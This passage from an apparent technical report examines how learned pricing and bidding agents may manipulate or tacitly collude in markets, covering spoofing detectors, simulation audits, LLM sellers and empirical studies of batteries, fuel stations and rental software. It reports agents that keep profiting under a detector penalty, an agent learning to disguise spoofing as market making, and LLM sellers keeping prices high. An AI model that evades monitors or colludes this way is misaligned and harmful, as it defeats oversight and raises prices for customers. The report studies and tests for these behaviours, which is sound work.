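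Learned penalties have produced promising results in simulation. Byrd trained the spoofing detector on sequences of 20 actions, about 3 percent of which came from a hand-written spoofer, and it made almost no mistakes on new sequences from the same simulator. Byrd then tested two ways of using the detector's score. The first multiplied each profit by one minus the score, and the second made suspicious actions less likely before the agent chose. The agent's average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 with the first method and 0.043 with the second, and it still earned about $20,000 and $22,000 a day, respectively.

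Those profits are a warning sign because they are about forty times what the honest policy earned. The traders that watched the order book lost about $85,000 on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent could not spoof. The agent may have found a legitimate way to exploit these traders, or a form of manipulation that the detector missed. The multiplier can also be too weak to deter spoofing when spoofing is very profitable. At a score of 0.755, a profit of $61,764 still gives a reward of about $15,000, far more than honest trading earned.

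An agent that trains against a detector can also learn to evade it. Byrd describes work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making while a second network learned to catch it. Removing the agent's ability to cancel orders is more reliable than using a detector, if the task allows it. Byrd's restricted agent had a spoofing score near zero but earned only $405 a day. The restriction would not prevent a profitable round trip, which needs only ordinary purchases and sales.

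## Testing learned policies for collusion in simulation

An agent that cannot profit by distorting prices on its own may still learn to collude tacitly with its rivals. To check for this, a developer has to train several agents in the same simulated market, compare their prices with the competitive benchmark, and work out what sustains any gap.

### Two batteries with a reason to hold back

Suppose two batteries like the one in the earlier examples have different owners and share the same €60 price gap. If they trade q₁ and q₂ megawatts, the first battery earns

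$$\left(60 - 0.2\,(q_1 + q_2)\right) q_1 - 0.2\,q_1^2$$

and its most profitable trade is 75 − 0.25q₂.

| First battery | Second battery | Price gap | First battery's profit | Second battery's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 60 MW | €36 | €1,440 | €1,440 |
| 50 MW | 50 MW | €40 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| 62.5 MW | 50 MW | €37.50 | €1,562.50 | €1,375 |

In the competitive benchmark, each of the two batteries trades 60 megawatts. If both cut back to 50, each earns €60 more. But if one then raises its trade to 62.5 while the other stays at 50, the first gains another €62.50 and the second earns less than it would under competition.

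A *punishment scheme* can remove this incentive to deviate, as in the earlier pricing example, and the punishment need not be permanent. Suppose that after any departure from 50 megawatts, both batteries trade 60 for two rounds and then return to 50. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the punishment costs the deviator about €111, more than it gained. A single round would cost only €57, too little to deter it.

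The *collusion index* shows where the average price lies between the competitive benchmark (0) and the monopoly price (1). For the batteries, a gap of €36 scores 0 and a gap of €40 scores 1, so a gap of €39 scores 0.75. The choice of zero strongly affects the score. Two price takers would each trade 75 megawatts and leave a gap of €30, and if the index started there, ordinary competition would score 0.6. Some studies apply the same scale to profits, and this report calls the result the *profit gain*.

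### The experiment behind the concern

Most of the current concern goes back to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let pairs of Q-learning agents set prices against each other. Each firm pays 1 per unit and picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

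where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take the whole market. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. At the monopoly price each firm earns about 0.34 per period, and a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays put earns about 0.41.

Each agent chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it has 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 estimated values. The learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, and the share of random prices falls gradually to zero. Training stops once an agent's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

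The agents ended up charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices rose back over the next few periods. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. That interpretation is why high prices in a simulation became a concern for competition authorities.

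Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, reproduced the result by translating the original Fortran code into Python, and found profit gains of 70 to 90 percent and the same price wars after a price cut. A translation is a good check for programming errors, but it can't establish whether the price wars keep prices high.

### Four explanations for high prices

*Learned punishment* is the original explanation. Its best recent support comes from *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), which replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a neural-network method similar to the DDPG algorithm described earlier. The average profit gain was about 30 percent after 50,000 periods, compared with about a million periods for Q-learning. In 36 percent of tests, cutting the price for one period to maximize immediate profit was unprofitable overall. In those tests, the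 rival matched the cut, and then both agents raised prices together in small steps. When Frick extended these unprofitable cuts to five periods, 83 percent of them were still unprofitable.

The 36 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure did not rise along with prices. It was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. Rivals' responses are better evidence, though Frick shows them mainly for the runs that passed the test.

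*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) found clearer punishment in a simpler market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Pairs of Q-learning agents charged 3.97 on average, and in 81.4 percent of runs they learned strategies that made deviations unprofitable.

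The 100 policies that scored best on Werner's measure of profit and robustness all followed the same rule, known as *win-stay, lose-shift*. An agent charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. A firm that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 instead of 120, then only 30 in the next round, so one round of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable. In 39 percent of all runs with the same learning settings, the agents learned some version of this rule.

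Too little exploration is the main rival explanation. An agent that stops experimenting early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this can happen to Q-learning agents that start with no information. The proof uses one possible path, in which every firm happens to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. Afterwards, each firm knows that this price earns money and has no evidence about any other. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration determines which price the agents get stuck on. The proof shows that lock-in is possible, but a single chance path is weak evidence of how common it is.

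Experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes suggest the same thing. When short-sighted agents updated their estimates for every price in each period, including prices they had not charged, their prices reached the competitive level. In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues object that Asker's algorithms explored mechanically, while theirs explored at random and learned genuine collusion. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that Calvano and colleagues' agents explored enough.

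*Correlated estimation errors* can keep prices high even when agents have no memory and so cannot punish each other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Suppose the two batteries usually switch between 50 and 60 megawatts at the same time. Each records €1,500 for trading 50 and €1,440 for trading 60, so it learns to prefer 50, even though trading 60 against a rival that stayed at 50 would have earned €1,560. The estimates are wrong because they attribute the effect of the rival's move to the battery's own. Banchio and Mantegazza expected memory to increase collusion further by making punishment possible, so their explanation doesn't rule out the original one.

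The last explanation is that agents learn *conventions specific to one pair*. Calvano and colleagues noticed this when they matched trained agents with new partners and let them continue learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues repeated the test with learning switched off, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. They concluded that each agent had overfitted to its training partner. But collusion survived a change of partner when agents could see only their own last price, so the overfitting depends on what the agents observe.

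### An audit of 1,024 pairs

These explanations predict different behavior off the usual path. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested several of them on the same agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in the Calvano market for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration.

The original findings held up. The average collusion index was 0.668. In 1,013 pairs, the rival lowered its price after a forced price cut. The one-period cut lost money overall in 92 percent of pairs.

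The same thing happened when the researchers forced an agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival dropped its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to where they had been. A price war after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the agents are deterring cuts, though they could still be punishing any departure from the agreed price.

The return to high prices is also less informative than it seems. Two fixed policies that look only at the last pair of prices must eventually repeat themselves, since there are only 225 states. In 914 pairs of agents, all 225 states led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned after 70 percent of forced price cuts, although they took about 14 periods, compared with five for the trained pairs.

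Rematching agents from different training runs had the largest effect, lowering the index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Agents also did badly against a rival that actually punished undercutting. The rival cooperated at first and would have continued, but 77 percent of the agents undercut it within four periods, setting off a permanent price war.

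Finally, the researchers calculated the best possible deviation against each agent's frozen partner, which raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Such a deviation can be profitable even though a single price cut usually loses money. Suppose a battery's rival responds to a trade of 62.5 megawatts by trading 60, but stays at 50 in response to a trade of 55, which it never encountered in training. Trading 55 in every round then earns €1,540 instead of €1,500, and a test that tries only 62.5 would miss this gain.

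Prices stayed high in this market because neither agent tried the deviations that would have been profitable, not because the agents had learned a punishment scheme that would hold against a clever opponent. The agents' data stayed consistent with their estimates, much as the performatively stable battery's data stayed consistent with its plan.

These results may not generalise far. The 17.5 percent figure applies when the rival never adapts and the deviator knows its every response. When the researchers trained five pairs of agents until they met Calvano's stopping rule, the figure fell to 10.4 percent. Werner may also have found such effective punishment because Werner's agents explored more. In the two-firm case, they had 216 values to learn and their exploration rate took about 69 million rounds to halve, while the audited agents had 3,375 values to learn in two million rounds.

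Exploration doesn't explain everything, though. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into 200 steps instead of 15 and kept the amount of training the same, the index fell to 0.23, so spreading exploration more thinly lowered prices in this case.

None of this makes the prices competitive. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) points out that a repeated game can have equilibria with non-competitive prices and no threats. Customers pay the higher price whether or not threats sustain it.

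### Agents that meet after training

Slow learning is a separate objection. The Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026) summarises work by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who find that Q-learning takes too long to collude for the profits to matter to a firm. Competitors would also have to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule tried outperformed it. The three researchers think this coordination would probably require an explicit agreement.

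The strength of this objection depends on the market. Frick's 50,000 periods would take almost six years with hourly prices, but less than six months in an electricity market that clears every five minutes. Firms can also train agents in a simulator first. The agents then face rivals they did not train with, so rematching is a realistic test of what would happen on the first day of use.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how much they colluded with their partners and how well they withstood an opponent trying to exploit them. They then matched policies from different runs for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, and let the agents keep learning. Each firm could choose its policy type and learning rate.

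When both firms had costs of 1, choosing a collusive policy and updating it quickly was an equilibrium, and it led to a profit gain of about 70 percent. When one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost firm did better by choosing a competitive policy, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived even larger cost differences, but their firms could not choose which policy to deploy. The audit and this study are compatible because the audit stopped all learning before it changed partners, and together they suggest that a collapse after rematching may be only temporary.

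Luo and colleagues also found that policies that had trained together reached profit gains above 80 percent with little or no further learning. High prices from the start may therefore be a warning sign that agents trained together.

Prices are often more competitive when sellers use different algorithms. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares ordinary Q-learning with two methods based on neural networks, PPO and DQN. Q-learning colluded more, while the other two generally priced close to the competitive level, and pairing PPO with DQN made high prices even less likely. However, Frick reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80 percent within about 5,000 periods by always charging high prices, without any punishment. The choice of algorithm therefore doesn't reliably predict behavior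 in a particular market.

### Four generators on a seven-bus grid

These tests are harder in electricity markets, because a generator behind a congested line can charge a high price without colluding with its rivals. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to distinguish high prices caused by congestion from those caused by collusion. Their simulated grid has seven buses, the points where generators and customers connect, and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts. Each generator learns how steeply its offers should rise with output. It sees its own output and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids.

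The researchers trained agents in 18 versions of this market, combining three levels of demand, three degrees of cost difference, and line limits either on or off. Markups were modest without line limits and much larger with them. The researchers then applied three criteria for tacit collusion to the three most informative cases, all of which had line limits.

| Criterion | Test | Two low-demand cases | Medium-demand case |
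|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals punish a deviation | Switch one generator to its most profitable immediate bid | Rivals lowered their bids, then gradually returned | No clear response, and the deviator kept its gain |
| The pattern depends on memory and patience | Retrain with very little memory and a very low discount factor | Bids did not fall consistently, but the punishment disappeared | Little change |
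| Deviating pays only at first | Let the generators take turns choosing their best immediate bids | Profits rose for the first deviators, then mostly fell below the learned level | No such pattern |

The researchers concluded that the two low-demand cases were consistent with tacit collusion and that the medium-demand case reflected ordinary market power. In the low-demand cases, demand was only 66 megawatts. Spare capacity may have made it easier for rivals to punish a firm that deviated, although the researchers didn't test this.

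The medium-demand result, the more convincing of the two, shows that a large markup can arise without any sign of coordination. The study measures markups against a market in which everyone bids at cost, so the markups include the withholding that a generator would choose on its own. This can make ordinary competition look like collusion, as in the battery example.

The evidence for collusion is weaker. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected short-sighted agents to bid more competitively, but the agents mostly did not. The researchers still counted the criterion as met because the punishment had disappeared, but an agent with almost no memory can hardly respond to a rival's earlier actions. High bids without punishment suggest that punishment was not the main thing keeping bids high. The study also did not force any generator to bid both more and less competitively and compare the responses,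 nor did it match generators from different runs.

Another concern is that, during training, the networks that valued each generator's bids could use joint market information, although the generators bid separately afterwards. Independent owners would not normally have this information, so a developer should train the agents separately and check whether the pattern remains.

### People and language models as sellers

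People can also set prices above the benchmark, so it helps to compare algorithms with people in the same market. Werner had 313 participants play the simple pricing game described above, in three separate repeated games.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one algorithm | 1.32 |
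| One person and two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

Two algorithms colluded far more than two people, but replacing one of the two people with an algorithm made no significant difference. With three sellers, people improved with practice and reached 2.40 in their last game, about the same as three algorithms. The algorithms in the mixed markets had stopped learning, and Werner had chosen them because they did well against unfamiliar opponents, so these results may not apply to an ordinary trained agent. The results still suggest that adding a third seller is a particularly effective defence against algorithmic collusion.

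Sellers that run on large language models need no training in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four of them at a time in a version of the Calvano market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Each run lasted 200 periods.

When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and −15 percent for GPT. The GPT sellers lost customers because their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, earned less than half the competitive profit, and described the outcome as stable cooperation. Judged by profit alone, these markets would look competitive, even though their prices were above the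 monopoly level.

High prices did not seem to depend on punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. An opponent that noticed this could probably have exploited them.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent, while one with a seller from each provider reached 2 percent. Neither result differed significantly from the same-model markets after correction for multiple comparisons. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which set slightly lower prices.

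Lee used the cheapest model from each provider with reasoning set to its minimum, so these figures are weak evidence about stronger models. In an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions changed how much GPT-4 sellers colluded. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. A developer should rerun the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

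### An order for the tests

The steps below start with the tests that are easiest to run. If prices in the second step are at the competitive benchmark, the developer can skip to the last step.

1. **Calculate the benchmarks.** Find the competitive and monopoly outcomes in the simulator that trains the agents, as well as the price-taker outcome. In a market too complex to solve, let the agents take turns choosing their best immediate action, from several starting points. If prices are above the price-taker level but not above the competitive benchmark, the cause is ordinary market power.
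2. **Train many independent groups.** Use a different random seed for each, stop the learning, and record both the collusion index and the profit gain. If both are high, the agents may be colluding. A high price with a low profit suggests that they have failed to find a good price, which still harms customers.
3. **Look for the best deviation.** Hold the rivals' policies fixed and calculate the best response, or train a new agent against them if the market is too large for an exact calculation. A large gain means that the agents have not learned how much undercutting pays, so more exploration may bring prices down. If nobody can gain, the high prices are likely to last.
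4. **Force deviations in both directions.** Try small and large price cuts, for one round and for many, and then price increases. Run the same test on random policies as a control. Punishment is the likely explanation if rivals' responses make every kind of cut unprofitable. If rivals respond in the same way to everything, the test can't tell punishment from a simple return to habit.
5. **Retrain without memory.** Remove all information about past prices but leave the discount factor unchanged. If prices stay high, punishment is not necessary to explain them, and correlated errors or too little exploration become more likely. If prices fall, memory matters, which is consistent with punishment but doesn't prove it.
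6. **Change the partners.** Match frozen agents with agents from other runs and with different algorithms. If prices remain high, the agents have learned a strategy that could work in many markets, which is the most worrying result. If prices collapse, the agents had a convention that worked only within their group. Turn learning back on and measure how long collusion takes to return, in days of market time.
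7. **Test the market the agents will enter.** Include realistic differences in cost and capacity, changing demand, the expected number of competitors, and any software or data they share. Collusion that appears only between identical agents is a smaller risk if every competitor builds its own, but a serious one if they all buy the same product.

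## Testing for coordinated bidding in real market data

In real markets, researchers have to look for signs of coordination in what firms did, because the software is private and usually only bids, output and prices are public. They can't freeze an agent's policy, give it a new partner or retrain it without memory, as they could in a simulator. Much of this work concerns competitors that use the same provider. The worry is that one company's software bids for all of them, whether or not any agent has learned to collude.

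### Why matching bids are weak evidence

Suppose two separately owned batteries use the same provider's bidding software, and the price at six o'clock is $100 per megawatt-hour. Both batteries hold back their energy if the software forecasts $150 at seven, and both sell at six if it forecasts $80. An observer would see two competitors making similar bids and, in the first case, keeping supply off the market while prices were rising, even though the software may have acted for each owner separately.

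Eschenbaum, whose study of Australian batteries we cited in the first section, calls this *responsive bidding*. It can hurt customers even without coordination. In Eschenbaum's simplified model, moving capacity to fewer providers leaves the average price unchanged but makes the price follow the shared forecast more closely. If customers use more electricity when supply is tight, they pay more in those hours.

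High bids are just as ambiguous, because a battery that expects a better price later should ask for more now. A bidder that repeatedly gave up its own profit in a way that benefited a rival would be stronger evidence of coordination.

### Linking 42 batteries to 11 providers

Eschenbaum's data cover the bids and output of 52 batteries, and the market prices they faced, every five minutes from April 2025 to February 2026, excluding six days of extreme prices. The market operator doesn't record which software each battery uses, so Eschenbaum inferred it from company filings, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software, linking 42 batteries to 11 providers. Of these, 14 used Tesla's Autobidder and 10 used Fluence's Mosaic, together making up about two-thirds of the capacity linked to a provider.

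Some of these links are educated guesses. Half of the 14 Tesla assignments rest on indirect evidence, typically that the battery uses Tesla hardware, which Tesla usually sells with its own software. The study also has no way to detect when an owner changes provider. Random errors of this kind would probably hide a same-provider pattern rather than create one.

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing more data on stored energy, including how full each region's batteries were. Eschenbaum used this reform to study how shared information affects bids. The table shows the average within-day correlation between pairs of batteries, both for the price bands in which they offered energy and for the timing of their rebids.

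| Pair | Price bands, before | Price bands, after | Rebid timing, before | Rebid timing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different region | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different provider, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

Batteries with the same provider tend to rebid at the same moments even when they are in different regions, which suggests a common update schedule. The result for price bands is less clear. Eschenbaum reports that the correlation between same-provider batteries in one region rose by 0.045 relative to the correlation between those in different regions. But the same-region correlation hardly changed, and the gap widened because the cross-region correlation fell. The conclusion that the reform synchronised bids within a region therefore assumes that both correlations would otherwise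 have fallen together. The data also cover only three months before the reform, so seasonal changes could have contributed.

The reform may have helped batteries bid better. A small change to the energy bid would have earned the owner at least a dollar more in 21.7 percent of the sampled cases before the reform and in 8.8 percent after it. Software that serves each owner separately could produce all of these patterns, so Eschenbaum needed a different test for coordination.

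### Estimating the profit a battery gave up

To find out whether a battery gave up profit, Eschenbaum had to estimate what its energy would have been worth later and what the price would have been if the battery had sold more.

Eschenbaum calculated the value of stored energy by working backwards through the day. At ten in the evening, leftover energy is worth roughly what it would earn overnight. Five minutes earlier, it is worth either what it would earn if sold then or the value of keeping it, whichever is higher, and so on back to the morning. The calculation includes the battery's charge, the time, the price, demand and how full the region's other batteries are. Eschenbaum repeated it every week using the previous 90 days of data. Between three and ten in the evening, the median value was $163 per megawatt-hour for a nearly empty battery in a region with moderately full storage, and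 $38 when both the battery and the region's storage were full.

Before the reform, a battery's charge level was not public, so Eschenbaum reconstructed it from metered charging and discharging. Estimates from the same method closely tracked the figures published later, with a median correlation of 0.956.

To estimate the effect on price, Eschenbaum reran the auctions with one battery's bid changed, using an open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program. The copy's median error was only 5 cents, but it missed the actual price by more than a dollar in 27.5 percent of intervals. That matters because the median price effect in the study is $1.28. Some of the error should cancel out if the program calculates the price both with and without the change.

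Each bid change makes the battery sell more. Like an ordinary rebid, it moves capacity between price bands, here from just above the clearing price into the band where the market cleared. The final test used 49,481 changes between 4 and 10 p.m., from 12 batteries running Tesla's software and seven running Fluence's.

### The conduct test

A *conduct test* is a way to infer whose profit a firm's choices appear to maximise. Suppose two separately owned batteries use the same provider. In one five-minute interval, the first sells 2 megawatt-hours and the second sells 4, at a price of $100 per megawatt-hour. The first could sell one more megawatt-hour, which would lower the price to $99.

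If the extra megawatt-hour would be worth $94 later, selling it now gains $5. The first battery also loses $1 on each of the 2 megawatt-hours it was already selling, so its owner would be $3 better off. The second battery would lose $4. Software that serves only the first owner should make the change. If it doesn't, one possible reason is that it also counts the rival's profit, with some weight λ. Holding back then makes sense only if

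$$3 - 4\lambda \le 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \ge 0.75$$

A weight of 0 means the software ignores the rival's earnings, and a weight of 1 means it counts a dollar for the rival as much as a dollar for its own client.

One missed opportunity proves little, so the test combines thousands. For each possible weight, it calculates the combined gain from each change the battery could have made but didn't. A positive gain contradicts that weight, because software using it would have made the change. The test squares the positive gains, averages them and picks the weight with the lowest average. An invented example with three changes illustrates this, using totals instead of averages.

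| Unused bid change | Owner's gain | Effect on rival | Combined gain, λ = 0 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | −$4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| B | $2 | −$1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | −$1 | −$3 | −1 | −3.25 | −4 |
| Sum of squared positive gains | | | 13 | 1.56 | 1 |

The best weight is 1, which removes 92 percent of the contradictions. It is still unclear why the two batteries did not make change B, which would have raised their combined earnings.

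### Weights near one, but a modest fit

Eschenbaum estimated the weight separately for different levels of provider concentration, measured as the provider's share of all battery capacity that owners offered within one price band of the clearing price. The fit columns show how much of the contradiction the estimated weight removes.

| Provider's share near the margin | Tesla weight | Tesla fit | Fluence weight | Fluence fit |
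|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Between 30 and 70 percent, the batteries behaved as if the software gave other clients' profits nearly full weight, and the 95 percent confidence sets for that weight exclude zero. Below 30 percent, the estimated weight of 1 is uninformative because it barely improves the fit. Above 70 percent, too few intervals had at least two owners to draw a conclusion.

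The software may behave the same way below the threshold as above it. If the rival in the example had sold only 1 megawatt-hour, it would have lost $1, and even software that maximised joint profit would have made the change. When few other clients are near the margin, there is little profit to protect, so such software would show little detectable restraint. But this doesn't explain why the fit improves so suddenly at 30 percent.

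The modest fit is a bigger concern, because even with the best weight, at least 72 percent of the contradictions remain for Tesla and 82 percent for Fluence. Most of the profit that these batteries seem to have missed therefore has some other explanation, such as errors in the estimated value of stored energy. The study also limits the weight to between 0 and 1, so an estimate of exactly 1 could mean that the best fit lies higher. Since a provider has no obvious reason to value a rival's dollar above its own client's, an unrestricted estimate well above 1 would suggest that rivals' losses are a proxy for something the model leaves out.

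The best evidence that the provider matters is a comparison with placebo groups. A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, so counting rivals' losses could appear to explain a battery's restraint whichever rivals are counted. Eschenbaum therefore replaced the provider's other clients with batteries that had different providers and owners, matched on number and capacity. None of 500 such groups improved the fit as much as the real group, for either provider. For Tesla, the real group removed 19.6 percent of the contradictions, compared with an average of 13.2 percent for the placebo groups. For Fluence, the figures were 9.7 and 2.1 percent. Shared software seems to matter, but about two-thirds of the improvement for Tesla also appears with an arbitrary group of similar batteries.

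### Other reasons to hold back

A private cost of discharging, such as wear or a warranty limit, could also make an owner hold back. For Fluence, a cost of $8 to $28 per megawatt-hour, depending on the provider's share, would explain the restraint as well as the estimated weight does. Eschenbaum considers most of these costs too high, because finer or coarser numerical settings changed the estimated value of stored energy by less than $11. But that figure only measures the precision of the calculation, and the owner's true costs could differ from the model's by more. Private costs are a weaker explanation for Tesla, because in two of the four ranges no cost per megawatt-hour would be enough to explain the restraint.

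The pattern could also come from hindsight, since a change may look profitable only because the researcher knows the actual price. Eschenbaum found the opposite of what hindsight would produce, as the pattern was strongest for rebids in the last 15 minutes before dispatch, when the next price is easy to predict, and vanished for bids made more than an hour ahead. However, the value of keeping energy depends on prices later in the evening, which are still uncertain 15 minutes before dispatch. If a provider's forecast of those prices was too high, all its clients would have held back too much. The placebo groups make such an error a less likely explanation but can't rule it out, because their batteries used other forecasts.

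Ownership may be the most important thing to check. The test is supposed to need at least two owners of Fluence batteries in Queensland, but the study's mapping lists Akaysha as the participant for both batteries there. The mapping also names Eku as a partner in two of Fluence's four Victorian batteries. Tesla's Victorian group includes three units at one Melbourne site, listed under two companies. If the test counted batteries with a common owner as rivals, a weight near one would be expected even without coordination. To check the method, Eschenbaum estimated the weight that owners gave to their *own* other batteries and found the expected weight of 1 for Tesla's clients. Repeating the main test with batteries grouped by ultimate owner and joint venture would show how much the result depends on common ownership.

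The test found no coordination in the markets for frequency services, where batteries are paid to stand ready to stabilise the grid. This is weak evidence, because all the bid changes in those markets combined would have changed the profits of rivals with the same provider by less than $5.

### Does the software learn?

The test does not require a learning agent and would give the same result for a trained policy, a fixed formula or a human trader who handled several clients.

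Fluence told the regulator that Mosaic's machine learning is in the price forecasts, although Cate, a director at Fluence, describes Mosaic as "AI-optimized bidding".

A provider could unintentionally produce a weight near one if it tried several default settings on historical data for all its clients and kept the one with the highest total profit. This would train competitors for their combined profit, as in the earlier example of ten batteries, even though each battery's software runs separately. The provider may also have a financial motive. Eschenbaum mentions that Tesla's standard arrangement gives it a share of revenue, so it would earn more if its clients' total revenue rose. Neither point is evidence that this happened.

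Competition between providers should discourage coordinated bidding. RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, reports that newer companies such as Optigrid now compete with Tesla and Fluence. An owner whose battery gave up profit for rivals would have a reason to switch providers, but might not notice the loss. In the sampled intervals where the rivals' losses would justify holding back, the owners gave up about $28,600 in total over ten months, while other clients of the same providers kept about $54,200. The clients gained as a group, and the loss to any one of them was small enough to be mistaken for forecast error.

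### What the $5.5 million leaves out

A small price increase can cost customers far more than it earns the batteries. In the example, the two batteries together gain $1 when the first holds back. If the region uses 6,000 megawatts, its customers pay about $500 more in those five minutes.

Eschenbaum made a similar calculation for 896 combinations of region and interval. For each, he found the change that would have earned an owner the most and multiplied the resulting fall in price by regional demand. The median fall was $1.28 per megawatt-hour, the average was $2.70 and the largest was about $59. Scaled up to a full year, the total is about 5.5 million Australian dollars, of which $3.1 million relates to Tesla and $2.4 million to Fluence.

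Eschenbaum calls this a conservative estimate because only one owner changes its bid at a time, and the price would fall further if several batteries stopped holding back together. That is true, but the estimate could also be too high for other reasons. A battery that sells more at six o'clock has less to sell at eight, so the later price may rise. Rivals might also offer less once the price fell. In about a fifth of the 896 cases, selling more would have been profitable even after fully counting the rivals' losses, so coordination doesn't explain the restraint there. The estimate is best read as a rough indication of the effect's size. The effect could grow quickly, since batteries made up 46 percent of the 64 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect in December 2025.

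### German fuel stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. According to a summary with the same title by Clark and Ershov (2023), the researchers tracked how often each station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals, to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

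Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station facing weaker competition might be more likely to buy it, and its margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters often encourage or subsidise new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

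The comparison between local markets is more informative. Software that only predicted demand better should also help a station with no local competitors, but margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. Bichler and colleagues quote 28 percent for two-station markets, a figure from a 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues.

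Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This difference is better evidence of punishment than the response to cuts would be by itself, since the simulated agents in the previous section reacted to changes in both directions. It still isn't proof, because vigorous competition also leads stations to match price cuts quickly.

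The study is evidence that adoption raised margins, provided that brands didn't change something else about pricing at the same time, but it doesn't show that a shared provider was responsible. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a developer whose software German stations widely adopted, but nobody outside the industry knows which stations used which software, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census. They also note that developers reveal little about their algorithms, so the evidence that these systems learn comes mainly from promotional material.

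### US rental housing

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), landlords use one of its algorithms for nearly one in four US rentals in multifamily buildings.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) draws on hand-collected data about which management companies used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Companies using the software cut rents faster in downturns and raised them faster in recoveries, as one would expect from responsive pricing. An earlier version of the paper also reports that, during recoveries, areas with more users had higher rents and more empty apartments.

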